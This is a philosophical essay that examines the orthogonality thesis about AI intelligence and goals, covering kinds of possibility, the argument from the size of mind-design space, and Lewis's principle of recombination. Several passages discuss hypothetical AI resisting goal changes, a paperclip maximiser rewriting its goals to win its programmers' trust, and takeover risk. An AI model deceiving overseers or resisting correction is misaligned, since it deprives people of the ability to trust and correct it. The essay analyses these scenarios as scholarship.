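# Can any goal go with any level of intelligence? Conceivability, recombination and the space of possible minds

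## The orthogonality thesis and the kinds of possibility

The paperclip maximiser is an imaginary artificial intelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used it in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) to illustrate his view that a superintelligence need not share human motives. By superintelligence he meant any intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Such a machine could care only about paperclips, resist every attempt to change that goal, and convert first the Earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories.

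Nine years later he turned the illustration into a general claim, the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom (2012) writes in *The Superintelligent Will*, "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." He adds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go together with "more or less any final goal". Orthogonal lines meet at a right angle, as the axes of a graph do. Here one axis is intelligence and the other is goals. Each point stands for a possible agent, and an agent's position on one axis does not restrict its position on the other. The graph isn't meant literally, since goals have no natural order from less to more.

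The orthogonality thesis matters chiefly as a premise in the argument that AI could end humanity. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) reconstructs the standard version of that argument from two claims. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. The second is the thesis itself, that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Without the second claim, an optimist can answer that a sufficiently intelligent machine would come to see that people matter, and would treat them accordingly. The thesis implies that we can't count on this. But it is stated in terms of what "could in principle" be the case, and that phrase can mean several quite different things.

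### Intelligence, final goals and rationality

Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, a longer defence of the thesis, would prefer the word "efficiency", because only an agent's success in achieving its goals across varied situations matters, whatever goes on inside it. Müller and Cannon object that writers on superintelligence also use "intelligence" for the whole range of human cognitive ability, which includes reflecting on one's goals and revising them. They accept the thesis for instrumental intelligence but doubt it for general intelligence. If they are right, the argument that superintelligence threatens catastrophe uses the word in two different senses, though the thesis still holds in Bostrom's sense.

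Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, distinguish final goals, which an agent values in their own right, from instrumental goals, which serve only as means to something else. A paperclip maximiser might spend a century on metallurgy to make more paperclips, without caring about metallurgy itself. Armstrong offers an informal test for whether a system has a goal: it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If it ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, ice cream is presumably among its goals.

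Bostrom avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it to judge goals. Derek Parfit, for instance, thought it irrational to be indifferent to one's pain on future Tuesdays. Bostrom need not dispute this, since a person with that indifference might still plan superbly. He makes the same point about morality. Even if there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully grasps them is moved to act on them, an agent might excel at planning but lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them fully.

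This can look like settling the question by definition. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, replies that a machine able to enclose a star in solar collectors is just as powerful whether or not anyone calls it intelligent. The reply seems right about the word "intelligent", but no choice of words can settle whether an agent can be extremely good at planning without the other faculties that accompany that skill in humans.

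### The exceptions Bostrom allows

Bostrom lists some constraints on which goals can go with which levels of intelligence. A very unintelligent system might be unable to have very complex motives, because such motives need memory. An agent may count as having a goal only if the goal guides its decisions, which also takes processing power and perhaps intelligence. And a mind that can modify itself and has an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

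Armstrong writes more bluntly that the thesis, "taken literally", "is false". One of his counterexamples is an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement (roughly, a true statement that a given formal system cannot prove) of the being it would be if it were more intelligent. As the agent becomes more intelligent, the statement it wants to prove changes. He therefore defends a restricted thesis, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal of feasible complexity that does not intrinsically refer to the agent's own intelligence. A goal that takes five planets' worth of material to write down is not of feasible complexity. But an agent may be able to have a goal that is impossible to achieve. For example, it could try to refute a basic rule of classical logic, even though it would certainly fail.

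*How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) compares Bostrom's paper with his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and finds that he calls these constraints "weak" in the paper but drops the adjective in the book. In both, he insists that they should not obscure the main point. The essay objects that, strictly speaking, they defeat it, since they exclude indefinitely large regions of the graph. Whether this objection is fair depends on exactly how the thesis is stated.

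### Four kinds of possibility

Bostrom specifies in a footnote that the thesis implies almost any combination of goal and intelligence is *logically* possible. It does not imply the much stronger claim that giving a superintelligence some chosen goal would be practically easy, even for people who knew how to build the intelligence.

Philosophers often describe the differences in terms of possible worlds. A possible world is a way things could have been, specified in every detail, such as one in which you got up later today or one in which life never developed on Earth. A statement is possible if it is true in at least one such world and necessary if it is true in all of them. We can talk this way without deciding what possible worlds are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) uses everyday sentences to show how many meanings "cannot" can have, from "cannot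 be both a bachelor and married" to "cannot get from London to New York in less than one hour".

Conceptual possibility is the most permissive kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* defines a thing as conceptually possible if no conceptual truth rules it out. A married bachelor is conceptually impossible because "bachelor" means "unmarried man". An agent that wants paperclips as a final goal and yet wants them only as a means to wealth is impossible in the same way, and we can know this without looking for one.

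Metaphysical possibility depends on what things are, as well as on what words mean. Water without hydrogen is the usual example of something metaphysically impossible. The everyday meaning of "water" does not mention hydrogen, but a liquid without hydrogen would be a different substance, however similar it looked. A more contested example is a creature physically identical to a human being but without any consciousness. Some philosophers hold that the physical facts necessitate the mental ones, even though pure reasoning could not derive the mental from the physical. On their view, the creature is impossible even though its description contains no contradiction.

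Something is nomologically possible if the actual laws of nature allow it. Nothing can outrun light, so the laws rule out a faster-than-light spaceship, and also a mind spread across a galaxy that consults all its parts before answering a question within a second. Many philosophers believe that the laws could have been different, which would make both metaphysically possible, but others disagree.

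Practical possibility is narrower still and changes with time. Nobody can fly from London to New York in under an hour, since no one has built a plane that fast. Similarly, nobody today can make a digital copy of a particular human mind, although it would break no known law of nature and Armstrong treats it as one route to artificial intelligence.

On this ordinary picture, each kind of possibility lies inside the one before it. The laws of nature permit whatever people can build, and whatever the laws permit involves no contradiction, but neither inference works in reverse. This is easy to forget when the thesis is stated in its shortest form, as when *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) describes it as the claim that an arbitrarily intelligent system can have arbitrary goals "without contradiction". Freedom from contradiction is the least demanding of the four tests. A paperclip maximiser that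 could exist only under different physics would threaten no one, so an argument about danger must establish at least nomological possibility. Armstrong argues separately that agents with arbitrary goals exist in theory, given impossible amounts of computing, that they could exist in our world, and that people could build them if they could build AI at all.

Critics also have to specify which kind of possibility they mean. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls paperclip scenarios "highly unrealistic" because they assume that intelligence is absolutely separate from values, whereas evolved intelligence is inherently value-laden. That might be true of every mind evolution has produced, but it wouldn't refute Bostrom's claim. A refutation would have to show that intelligence is tied to values in every possible mind, or at least in every mind the laws of nature permit.

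### The thesis with its quantifiers

Without its hedges, the thesis says that for every final goal *G* and every level of intelligence *n* there is a possible agent with both. In symbols, with ◇ for "it is possible that":

∀*G* ∀*n* ◇∃*x* (*x* has final goal *G* and *x* has intelligence *n*)

The unhedged thesis is universal, so it is false if there is even one pair of goal and intelligence level that no possible agent combines. If Bostrom is right about memory, there is such a pair, because an agent that can retain only a few facts could not have a goal whose description fills a library.

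This is why the thesis includes the words "more or less". Müller and Cannon take them to cover paradoxical cases, such as goals that imply reducing one's intelligence, and not to signal any ethical limit. Miller and colleagues read the thesis as an indication of what one should typically expect to be possible. Both readings allow exceptions, which makes it less clear what would refute the thesis. Counting exceptions will not help much, because there are infinitely many goals and a mind with a small fixed memory can represent only finitely many of them. At low levels of intelligence, the impossible pairs may therefore vastly outnumber the possible ones. Still, the exceptions that defenders concede clearly arise because the goal is too large or because it refers to the agent's own intelligence, and the goal of making paperclips has neither feature. A damaging exception would be a simple goal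 that does not refer to intelligence and that no highly intelligent agent could have.

The order of the quantifiers also matters. The thesis claims that for each goal there is some possible agent that has it, which doesn't imply that an engineer could load every goal into a single design. A comment under the forum post *orthogonality is expensive* makes this point against the idea that the thesis is about cleanly separating a given system's goals from its core intelligence. Arbital gives the example of AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that works from a reward signal. It can care only about direct functions of its sensory data, and it would be hard to make it care about creating diamonds out in the world. This doesn't refute the thesis, which requires only one suitable agent for each goal among all possible designs.

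Armstrong asks only which combinations of goal and intelligence are possible, not whether one agent could move between them, as "freely vary" also suggests. This distinction weakens some supposed counterexamples. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximiser that rewrites its own goals so that its programmers will trust it. They count this case against orthogonality because the rewriting depends on how intelligent the machine is. But by their own account, a machine far more powerful than everything around it would have no such motive, so high intelligence combined with a pure paperclip goal remains possible in some environment. Their cases refute only the stronger claim that goal and intelligence are compatible in every environment.

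*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives a much weaker version of the thesis than the formula above, namely that high intelligence does not *guarantee* any particular final goal. This would be true even if superintelligent agents could have only two final goals, as long as neither was compulsory. It may still be nearly enough to unsettle the optimist, who was relying on a guarantee.

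### Weak and strong orthogonality

Jessica Taylor argues in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, that the main ambiguity in the orthogonality thesis is in the phrase "could in principle". Perhaps an agent exists, in the mathematical sense, for every pairing of goal and intelligence, but some pairings are far more natural and likely than others. To clarify this, she uses the formulations of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, which separate two claims.

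Arbital explains the weak and strong theses by imagining that aliens offer humanity enormous wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty in working out how to make a great many, and they would still remember to eat. The weak thesis is that, because this problem is tractable, there is a possible agent that solves it simply because it wants paperclips. The strong thesis adds that this agent need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to anything, and that it faces no difficulty beyond that of making paperclips. The strong thesis would be false if, for example, an agent could keep wanting paperclips only if it had a defect that hid their pointlessness from it, and that defect also limited its intelligence. Neither thesis covers goals that nobody could pursue effectively however much they were paid, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

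In the discussion beneath the entry, Yudkowsky suggests that a paperclip maximiser 95 per cent as cognitively efficient as any other agent with equal resources, and about as advanced technologically, would still vindicate the strong thesis. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had assumed a stricter standard, under which the efficiency gap must shrink towards zero as systems grow more sophisticated. He considered a version requiring only 50 per cent efficiency very likely, but thought 99 per cent confidence far too high even for that version.

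### Hume's theory of motivation and the three supports

David Hume thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* gives an example. Believing that an antibiotic will cure an infection may not move you to take it unless you also believe that you have the infection and either want to be cured or judge that you ought to treat it. Neil Sinhababu, who defends a version of this Humean theory, also claims that reasoning can change a desire only if the premises include another desire. Kant, in contrast to Hume, held that the judgement that an action is right can be motive enough, as Richard Holton (2009) explains in *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation*.

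One objection to orthogonality is that intelligence brings true beliefs, that some true beliefs motivate whoever holds them, and that a sufficiently intelligent agent must therefore acquire certain goals. This objection fails if Hume is right, but Bostrom does not want to depend on Hume. He suggests that an agent might have standing desires strong enough to override any motivation its beliefs produce, might be highly intelligent without ever forming the beliefs in question, or might have a mind so alien that nothing in it corresponds to belief and desire. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014) points out that a convinced moral realist, who believes in objective moral facts, will reject the appeal to standing desires, because on that view moral beliefs are the ones most likely to override everything else.

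Defenders of the orthogonality thesis must show that the agents it describes are possible, as well as answer objections. They draw on three considerations. The first is the size of the space of possible minds, in which human minds form a small cluster. The second is recombination, which rests on a different principle of Hume's, that there are no necessary connections between wholly distinct things. The third is conceivability. Bostrom remarks that one can "easily conceive" of an artificial intelligence that wants only to count grains of sand, but this supports the thesis only if what people can conceive is a guide to what could exist.

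## The argument from the size of the space of possible minds

The phrase "the space of possible minds" is older than the orthogonality thesis. In 1984 the British philosopher Aaron Sloman proposed a research programme in "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds". He hoped that people from several disciplines would study the similarities and differences among many kinds of "behaving systems", rather than divide the universe into things with minds and things without. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) describes two levels of this work: a descriptive survey of what different minds can do, and an exploratory study that would try to explain those abilities by the virtual machines (roughly, the organisation of the software) that produce them. Sloman expected the space to contain many discontinuities.

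Sloman's title refers to the structure of the space, not its size. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan (2018) took up Sloman's phrase in *The Space of Possible Minds*, a talk published by the online magazine Edge. He includes in the space the animals on Earth, extraterrestrials, creatures that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that anyone might build. He asks whether anything sufficiently intelligent must also be conscious. He is inclined to think not, though he regards the question as unsettled. Abilities that occur together in humans might occur separately in a machine, which could be aware of its surroundings yet unable to suffer. The orthogonality thesis raises the same sort of question about intelligence and goals.

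In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky emphasises the size of the space of possible minds by describing a huge map. A tiny circle in one corner contains all humans, a slightly larger one contains all biological life, and the rest of the map is "the space of minds-in-general". The map lies within a still larger space of optimisation processes, including natural selection, which designs complicated machinery without being a mind.

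Bostrom opens his 2012 paper with a similar picture. The personalities of Hannah Arendt, the political philosopher, and Benny Hill, the television comedian, seem vastly different to us, but he writes that the two are close neighbours in "the wider space of all logical possibilities". If their brains lay side by side, you might be unable to tell which was whose, and a microscope would show the same layers of cortex, made of the same types of neuron. We think of the two as far apart only because we are used to comparing humans with one another.

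A footnote adds that differences which look small can have profound effects on how something functions. This concession matters because it means that Arendt and Hill are close together by one measure of distance but might be far apart by another, and there is no agreed measure. Still, Bostrom needs only the claim that possible minds vary far more than human minds do, which is very plausible and doesn't depend on exact distances.

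Bostrom's sand-counting machine, which he finds easy to conceive, offers a different kind of support from the map of possible minds. The machine is supposed to be one particular strange mind, while the map suggests that there is plenty of room for strange minds in general. The argument from size is meant to work even for minds that nobody has imagined in any detail.

### The million-bit argument

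Arbital gives the argument in numerical form. Suppose the space of minds is "a million bits wide", meaning that a million binary digits completely describe each design. There are 2^1,000,000 such descriptions, a number more than 300,000 digits long. The claim that some mind has a property *P* then has 2^1,000,000 chances to be true, since one example would be enough, and the claim that no mind has *P* has as many chances to be false.

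Versions of the argument differ in how many bits they allow for specifying a mind, though nobody seems to think it is weaker with a million than with a trillion. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* supposes a billion binary design choices. Yudkowsky's *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008) allows a trillion bits and applies the reasoning to persuasion, concluding that any argument, however convincing, will fail to persuade some possible mind.

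As support for orthogonality, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. There are enormously many possible mind designs, of which human minds are a tiny fraction.
2. If there are enormously many designs, then for almost any property, at least one design has it.
3. Being highly intelligent while having the final goal *G* is a property of mind designs.
4. Therefore, for almost any goal *G*, at least one possible mind is highly intelligent and has *G*.

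The second premise has to say "almost any", because some properties have no instances in a space of any size. No mind both has a memory and lacks one. To reach the conclusion we therefore need to know that the combination of high intelligence with *G* is not another such exception. That is the unstated premise:

5. High intelligence and *G* are not tied together, in the sense that nothing required for the one conflicts with anything required for the other.

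But the fifth premise is very nearly the orthogonality thesis itself, applied to *G*. If we accept it, the argument needs only a space with enough room for an intelligent mind and a description of the goal, not 2^1,000,000 designs. Someone who rejects the premise will say that the combination of intelligence and *G* is one of the exceptions, however many designs there are.

### A toy case with twenty bits

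Suppose that every possible mind is a string of 20 bits, so that there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, designs. A design is highly intelligent if its first ten bits have certain values, which leaves 1,024 intelligent designs. It has the goal of making paperclips if its next five bits have certain values. A design with both features has fifteen bits fixed and five free, so there are 2^5 = 32 such designs, or one in every 32,768.

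Suppose instead that the eleventh bit must be 1 for a design to want paperclips and 0 for it to be highly intelligent. There are still 512 highly intelligent designs and 32,768 that want paperclips, but no design is in both groups, because a bit cannot be 0 and 1 at once. Adding more bits would not produce such a design, since each new bit doubles the number of designs with both features, and that number is zero.

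| Bits in each design | Intelligent designs that want paperclips, without the conflict | With the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 32 | 0 |
| 30 | 32,768 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 2^999,985 | 0 |

If a combination of a goal and a level of intelligence is merely rare, a large enough space of possible minds will contain examples of it, but a space of any size will contain none if the two exclude each other.

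One reply is that the example allows only one way to be intelligent, whereas a bigger space might contain others. Suppose that a second kind of intelligence needs different values in the first ten bits and particular values in the sixteenth and seventeenth, but needs nothing from the eleventh. Twelve bits for intelligence and five for the goal leave three free, so eight designs have both. The reply is fair, and it explains why an incompatibility in the human brain, or in one type of computer program, wouldn't refute the orthogonality thesis. But it works here because the second kind of intelligence avoids the conflict. A space could contain a million kinds of intelligence that all need the eleventh bit to have a value the goal rules out, and we would have to know something about intelligence to tell whether it does.

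It also matters why the space is large. Yampolskiy treats minds as programs, which can be written as whole numbers, and proves that there are infinitely many of them. He copies a mind whose favourite number is *N*, changes the copy's favourite number to *N* + 1, and repeats this to get an endless series of different minds. He gets the same result by adding a delay of one nanosecond after each computational step, then two nanoseconds, and so on. The proof works if a different favourite number makes a different mind, but the new minds can all have the same goal and level of intelligence as the original. The 32 designs in the example might likewise differ only in their favourite numbers, from 0 to 31.

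Yampolskiy also notes that not every whole number encodes a mind. Presumably most strings of a million bits don't encode one either, let alone a highly intelligent one, so most of the 2^1,000,000 "chances" could not be examples of what the orthogonality thesis describes.

### Could size at least make the thesis probable?

A defender might answer that the argument is only meant to be probabilistic. Since we don't know of any conflict between intelligence and the goal of making paperclips, the size of the space might make it very likely that some design combines them.

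This can be put as a calculation. Let *N* be the number of designs, and suppose first that each has an independent probability *p* of being both highly intelligent and devoted to paperclips. The probability that at least one is both is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

which comes very close to 1 when *N* is large enough, even if *p* is minute. With 2^1,000,000 designs, *p* could be one in 10^300,000 and we would still expect about 10^1,030 examples. This is presumably what makes the million-bit argument feel so powerful.

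But the designs are not independent in this way. If intelligence conflicts with the goal in general, then every design fails for the same reason. Let *q* be the probability that there is such a general conflict. The probability of at least one example becomes

(1 − *q*) × [1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*]

As *N* grows, this approaches 1 − *q* and never exceeds it. Someone who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of a general conflict should be at most 70 per cent confident that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is possible, whether minds are a million bits long or a trillion. It might be reasonable to lower *q* on learning that the space has more varied routes to intelligence than we had thought, but not on learning only that it contains more designs.

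The argument relies on a rule of thumb that we should distrust universal claims about minds, because they have so many chances to be false. This rule also gives us reason to distrust the orthogonality thesis when it is stated without hedges. That version is partly a universal claim, that *every* goal can go with high intelligence, and there are a great many goals for which it could be false. Arbital makes the weaker claim that the space contains minds with "almost any kind of goal", but the argument from size can't establish which goals are the exceptions.

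### Minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5

Arbital raises the objection that its own case for orthogonality proves too much, meaning that the same reasoning would support a conclusion that its defenders reject. There are enormously many possible minds, so presumably some of them believe that 2 + 2 = 5. By the same reasoning, some of those minds should be brilliant.

The first of these conclusions is easy to accept, because people believe all sorts of things, but the second is much harder. A mind that gets simple addition wrong will have trouble with engineering, accounting and almost everything else, unless it keeps the belief separate from the rest of its thinking. We might therefore expect such minds to be weak, limited in how intelligent they could become, or more complicated to specify. A person who finds a final goal of making paperclips exceptionally weird will see that goal and the false belief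 about addition as similar cases, and the size of the space of possible minds gives that person no reason to treat them differently.

Arbital accepts this, and says that for someone who doesn't already believe in orthogonality, the argument from size supports at best an "ultraweak" version of the thesis. This version holds that some possible mind wants paperclips, but that mind may be stupid, defective or absurdly complicated. It is weaker even than the weak thesis in the previous section, which holds that some *highly intelligent* agent wants them.

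Anton Geraschenko (2016) presses a similar objection in a comment on the entry, using the example of an agent with circular preferences, which might prefer apples to pears, pears to plums, and plums to apples. The size of the space supports the existence of powerful agents like this just as well as it supports the existence of powerful paperclip maximisers, though defenders of orthogonality tell him that circular preferences don't count as goals. He compares the argument to claiming that some whole number must have two different prime factorisations "because there are so many integers". There are infinitely many whole numbers, but each one above 1 has only one prime factorisation. For example, 12 can be broken into primes only as 2 × 2 × 3.

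Yudkowsky replies that the argument from size is too crude to be more than an "intuition pump", a way of prompting a judgement without proving it. He agrees that if the argument settled the matter, it would prove far too much, including that agents with circular preferences are possible. He adds that nothing important would be lost by considering only agents without circular preferences, since these would still include both friendly machines and paperclip maximisers.

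That seems right about circular preferences, but Geraschenko's worry is more general. If circular preferences are excluded because they don't fit with intelligence, a better understanding of intelligence might exclude other goals too. If the possible goals are all those that our current understanding doesn't rule out, he argues, the orthogonality thesis is probably false. If they are whatever goals powerful agents can in fact have, the thesis is true by definition and uninformative. He expects that there could be theorems showing that great cognitive power restricts an agent's goals, but he doesn't offer one, and this is where his comparison with prime numbers is weakest. Mathematicians have proved that no number has two prime factorisations, but nobody has proved anything similar about intelligence and paperclips. The comparison shows that the size of the space of possible minds wouldn't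 help the orthogonality thesis if there were such a theorem, but it doesn't show that there is one.

### Why goals might differ from arithmetical beliefs

Arbital then argues that the likeness between wanting paperclips and believing that 2 + 2 = 5 does not hold once we look at what goals do. The first consideration comes from Hume, and some versions of it are no better than the argument from size. One version is that a mind's preference for curing cancer over making paperclips must have some cause, and that a mind with different causes would have a different preference. This is true, but it is equally true of the belief that 2 + 2 = 4.

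A better version relies on the claim that preferences are not facts about the material world that an agent has to get right to predict it. As Arbital puts it, there is no tiny preference relation "among the quarks". We could therefore alter the part of a machine that ranks outcomes without affecting the part that predicts what quarks will do. We don't seem to have a comparable reason to think we could alter its arithmetic without affecting its predictions, because prediction uses arithmetic.

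One might object that this separates ranking from predicting too neatly. An intelligent agent can't investigate everything, so it must decide which experiments to run and which questions to study, and those decisions involve some ranking of what is worth knowing. Arbital concedes this but replies that an agent can rank questions by their usefulness. A paperclip maximiser can rank them by how much the answers would help it make paperclips. Physics helps with that, so it will study physics, and it need not be curious about electromagnetism for its own sake. A machine that cares about happy people would study physics for similar reasons. By contrast, minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5 would clearly be worse at physics than minds that believe 2 + 2 = 4.

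The two also differ in how they respond to reflection. Suppose someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He will refuse it, because he doesn't want people to die and can see what the pill would lead him to do. In the same way, a paperclip maximiser would refuse to become a humanitarian, since that would mean fewer paperclips. A person who thinks the sky is green would also refuse a pill that made her think it was blue, because she would expect to end up with a false belief. But if she understands how her eyes work, she also has a reason to look up and change her mind. Looking up gives a paperclip maximiser no comparable reason to stop wanting paperclips.

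Geraschenko also objects that the Gandhi story shows only that agents will *try* to keep their preferences, not that they can become arbitrarily powerful while keeping them. An agent with circular preferences might want to keep those too, and they might limit how powerful it becomes. I think he is right that stability alone doesn't establish the weak thesis, but it does answer someone who thinks a paperclip maximiser would inevitably talk itself out of its goal.

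Finally, Arbital points to mathematical descriptions of agents in which the designer can freely choose the goal, though these agents would need huge amounts of computing power. No similarly straightforward design works well whatever answer to 2 + 2 the designer chooses. However much or little these descriptions prove, they are at least evidence about goals in particular.

These replies give some reason to accept the fifth premise, that high intelligence and an arbitrary goal are not tied together. None of them relies on the size of the space of possible minds. They would be just as good if that space were quite small, provided it contained an agent of the right kind.

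### Human motives as the default

The argument from size is better as a warning about how people think of unfamiliar minds. Bostrom borrows an example from Yudkowsky about the covers of old science fiction magazines, on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist apparently took for granted that a giant insect with a completely different evolutionary history would find her attractive. Yudkowsky suggests that the artist never thought about the insect's mind, and saw the woman as attractive in herself, regardless of who was looking.

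People easily assume that any mind will resemble a human one because the assumption usually holds for the people they meet. LessWrong's *Mind design space*, an entry in the wiki of an online forum about rationality and AI, observes that a person we have never met very probably feels happiness, sadness and anger, has the standard senses, and speaks a language. These traits result from pressures on our ancestors, and we cannot expect an alien or a machine to share them merely because it has a mind. Bostrom allows that an alien produced by evolution might well care about food, injury or its offspring, but says that an artificial mind need not care about any of these for its own sake, "not even to the slightest degree".

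The science writer Philip Ball draws a similar lesson without defending orthogonality. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Ball (2026) looks for minds in places as varied as plants, bacteria and machines, and argues that we should stop measuring all other minds against the human one.

This matters for a natural objection to the paperclip maximiser, that nothing so clever would spend its existence on something so dull. In Arbital's version, someone asks why a machine would pursue paperclips when it wouldn't have any fun that way. The questioner assumes that the machine wants to have fun. Everyone we have met may want fun, but they all have the same kind of brain, so they are poor evidence about minds in general. Someone who claims that *all* intelligent minds want fun, company or justice needs a reason that would apply to minds quite unlike ours.

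The warning applies in both directions, since the size of the space does not make either paperclips or kindness the default. Working out which goals are likely in the machines that people will build would take a further argument about how to count or weigh the possibilities. Geraschenko agrees that it is unreasonable to think every powerful AI must end up with the same goal, but he points out that there is another alternative to orthogonality, in which intelligence permits a wide variety of goals but still rules some out.

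## Lewis's principle of recombination

The argument from size needed an extra premise, that nothing required for high intelligence conflicts with anything required for the goal. A defender of orthogonality might hope for a general reason to believe this that doesn't depend on knowing much about minds. A well-known candidate from metaphysics is the principle of recombination, which the American philosopher David Lewis proposed in *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986). Very roughly, if two things are possible separately, they are possible together, and if they are possible together, either is possible without the other.

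Lewis needed the principle because of his modal realism, the view that other possible worlds are universes as real as ours. These universes are not at any distance from one another in space or time, so nobody could travel between them. On this view, unicorns are possible because some universe contains one, and if none did, unicorns would be impossible. Lewis therefore had to explain what guarantees that there are enough universes.

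Lewis wanted there to be "possibilities enough, and no gaps in logical space", which he called "plenitude". He first thought of requiring that every way a world could be is a way that some world is. But Lewis identified the ways a world could be with the worlds themselves, so, as Peter van Inwagen pointed out, the requirement means only that every world is identical to some world. Lewis conceded that this would be true if there were seventeen worlds, or one, or none. Alastair Wilson (2021), in *Plenitude and Recombination*, follows Lewis's search for a requirement with more content.

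He also wanted to state it without using the word "possible" or any equivalent. As Menzies explains in *Possibility and Conceivability*, Lewis hoped to reduce facts about what might be to facts about what there is. The reduction would be circular if his description of the worlds already relied on the idea of possibility.

### Dragons, unicorns and talking heads

In Lewis's rough statement of the principle, anything can coexist with anything else, provided they occupy different places, and anything can fail to coexist with anything else. If dragons and unicorns were each possible, but no dragon could ever stand next to a unicorn, something that ought to be possible would be missing. The same would be true if a talking head could exist attached to the rest of a human body but never on its own.

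Each thing belongs to only one of Lewis's worlds, so to combine a dragon from one world with a unicorn from another, we need a world that contains copies of both. Two things are intrinsic duplicates if they share all their intrinsic properties, the ones a thing has because of how it is in itself, whatever surrounds it. Two newly minted coins might be duplicates, with the same shape, mass and composition, even if one is in a bank and the other is at the bottom of a well. Being an uncle is not intrinsic, since it requires having a niece or nephew.

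For two things, the principle then comes to this:

- Coexistence: for any possible things *x* and *y*, some world contains a duplicate of *x* and a duplicate of *y* that do not overlap.
- Failure to coexist: for any possible things *x* and *y* that do not overlap, some world contains a duplicate of *x*, call it *x*′, and every duplicate of *y* in that world is part of *x*′.

The last clause is needed because *x* and *y* might be duplicates of each other. Suppose they are two coins exactly alike. Any world with a duplicate of *x* then also has a duplicate of *y*, namely the same coin, so the principle should instead give us a world with no second coin like it.

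Bricker (2018), in *All Worlds in One*, gives versions of the principle for any number of things, and adds that we can arrange the duplicates however we like within a possible spacetime. The dragon could be to the left of the unicorn or a mile above it. Lewis also allows any number of duplicates, so if one dragon is possible, a world with a thousand duplicates of it is possible too.

Schwarz remarks in *The Principle of Recombination for Individuals* that the exact wording is surprisingly hard to get right. Lewis suggested, roughly, that for any things we choose, some world contains duplicates of them "and nothing else". But suppose that one of the chosen things, *B*, consists of two duplicates of another, *A*. No world could contain one *B*, one *A* and nothing else, because *B* already contains two duplicates of *A*. Schwarz reports this objection, due to Daniel Nolan, in *A better Principle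 of Recombination?* and notes that without "and nothing else", the principle would no longer guarantee that things can exist apart.

The example also shows why the principle concerns *distinct* things, meaning things that have no part in common. A hand and the arm it belongs to are not identical, but they are not distinct in this sense because the arm includes the hand. Every duplicate of the whole arm therefore includes a duplicate of the hand, and this leaves no gap in the space of possibilities.

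Lewis added the proviso "size and shape permitting" to the principle. Two objects that each fill an infinite three-dimensional space won't both fit in one such space. They could coexist only in a roomier one, and Lewis didn't want recombination to settle whether a roomier one is possible. In a letter of 1983 he accepted a world with a five-dimensional spacetime, but said he wouldn't want to accept it because of recombination alone. Bricker takes the same view in his *Postscript to Principles* (2016).

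### From Hume's dictum to recombination

Lewis supported the principle by appealing to what philosophers now call Hume's dictum, the denial of necessary connections between distinct existences. Hume was mainly interested in causes. He thought that, as far as we can know by reason alone, "any thing may produce any thing", a remark that Millican (2019) discusses in *What Hume Really Thought about Causation*. Hume inferred that a cause could exist without its usual effect because we can conceive of it doing so.

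The principle follows fairly directly from the dictum. A head and the rest of a body are distinct. If every possible duplicate of the head came with a duplicate of the rest of the body, the head's existence would necessitate the existence of something distinct from it. The dictum rules this out, so some world contains the head without the rest of the body. Similarly, if no world contained duplicates of both the dragon and the unicorn, the dragon's existence would necessitate the absence of unicorns. If we count this as a necessary connection too, some world contains both.

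Bricker treats the denial of necessary connections and the denial of necessary exclusions as independent claims. A defender of orthogonality needs to deny necessary exclusions, because the thesis requires that a highly intelligent mind could exist with the goal of making paperclips. Denying only necessary connections would show at most that such a mind could exist without kindness.

The dictum by itself does not generate any worlds. It would be true even if all of reality consisted of one indivisible particle, since there would be no distinct things to connect. Alastair Wilson distinguishes two uses that recombination might have for Lewis: expressing the independence of distinct things, and generating new worlds from some initial stock. The copying and arranging make recombination suitable for generating worlds.

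Suppose, for example, that we start with a world containing only three particles, *a*, *b* and *c*, no two of them duplicates. Each selection of particles to keep gives us a world, such as *a* alone or *a* with *b*. There are 2^3 − 1 = 7 of these worlds, counting the original and leaving out the empty selection. Copying and rearranging the particles produces many more. But everything in these worlds consists of duplicates of *a*, *b* and *c*, so if none of the three has an intrinsic electric charge, recombination will not add one.

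### Armstrong's combinatorial theory

The philosopher David Armstrong (not to be confused with Stuart Armstrong, who defends the orthogonality thesis) developed a rival view in *A Combinatorial Theory of Possibility* (1989). He thought that our world is the only one, and that what is possible depends on how its elements could be recombined. These elements include particulars, which are individual things considered apart from their properties, and universals, which are features that different things can literally share, such as a precise mass. A particular having a universal is a state of affairs.

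In a *Critical Notice* of Armstrong's book, Lewis (1992) explains that only the universals matter to the recombination. The particulars are interchangeable and serve only to instantiate them. The number of particulars that actually exist doesn't set a limit either, because Armstrong allows that there could have been more things than there are.

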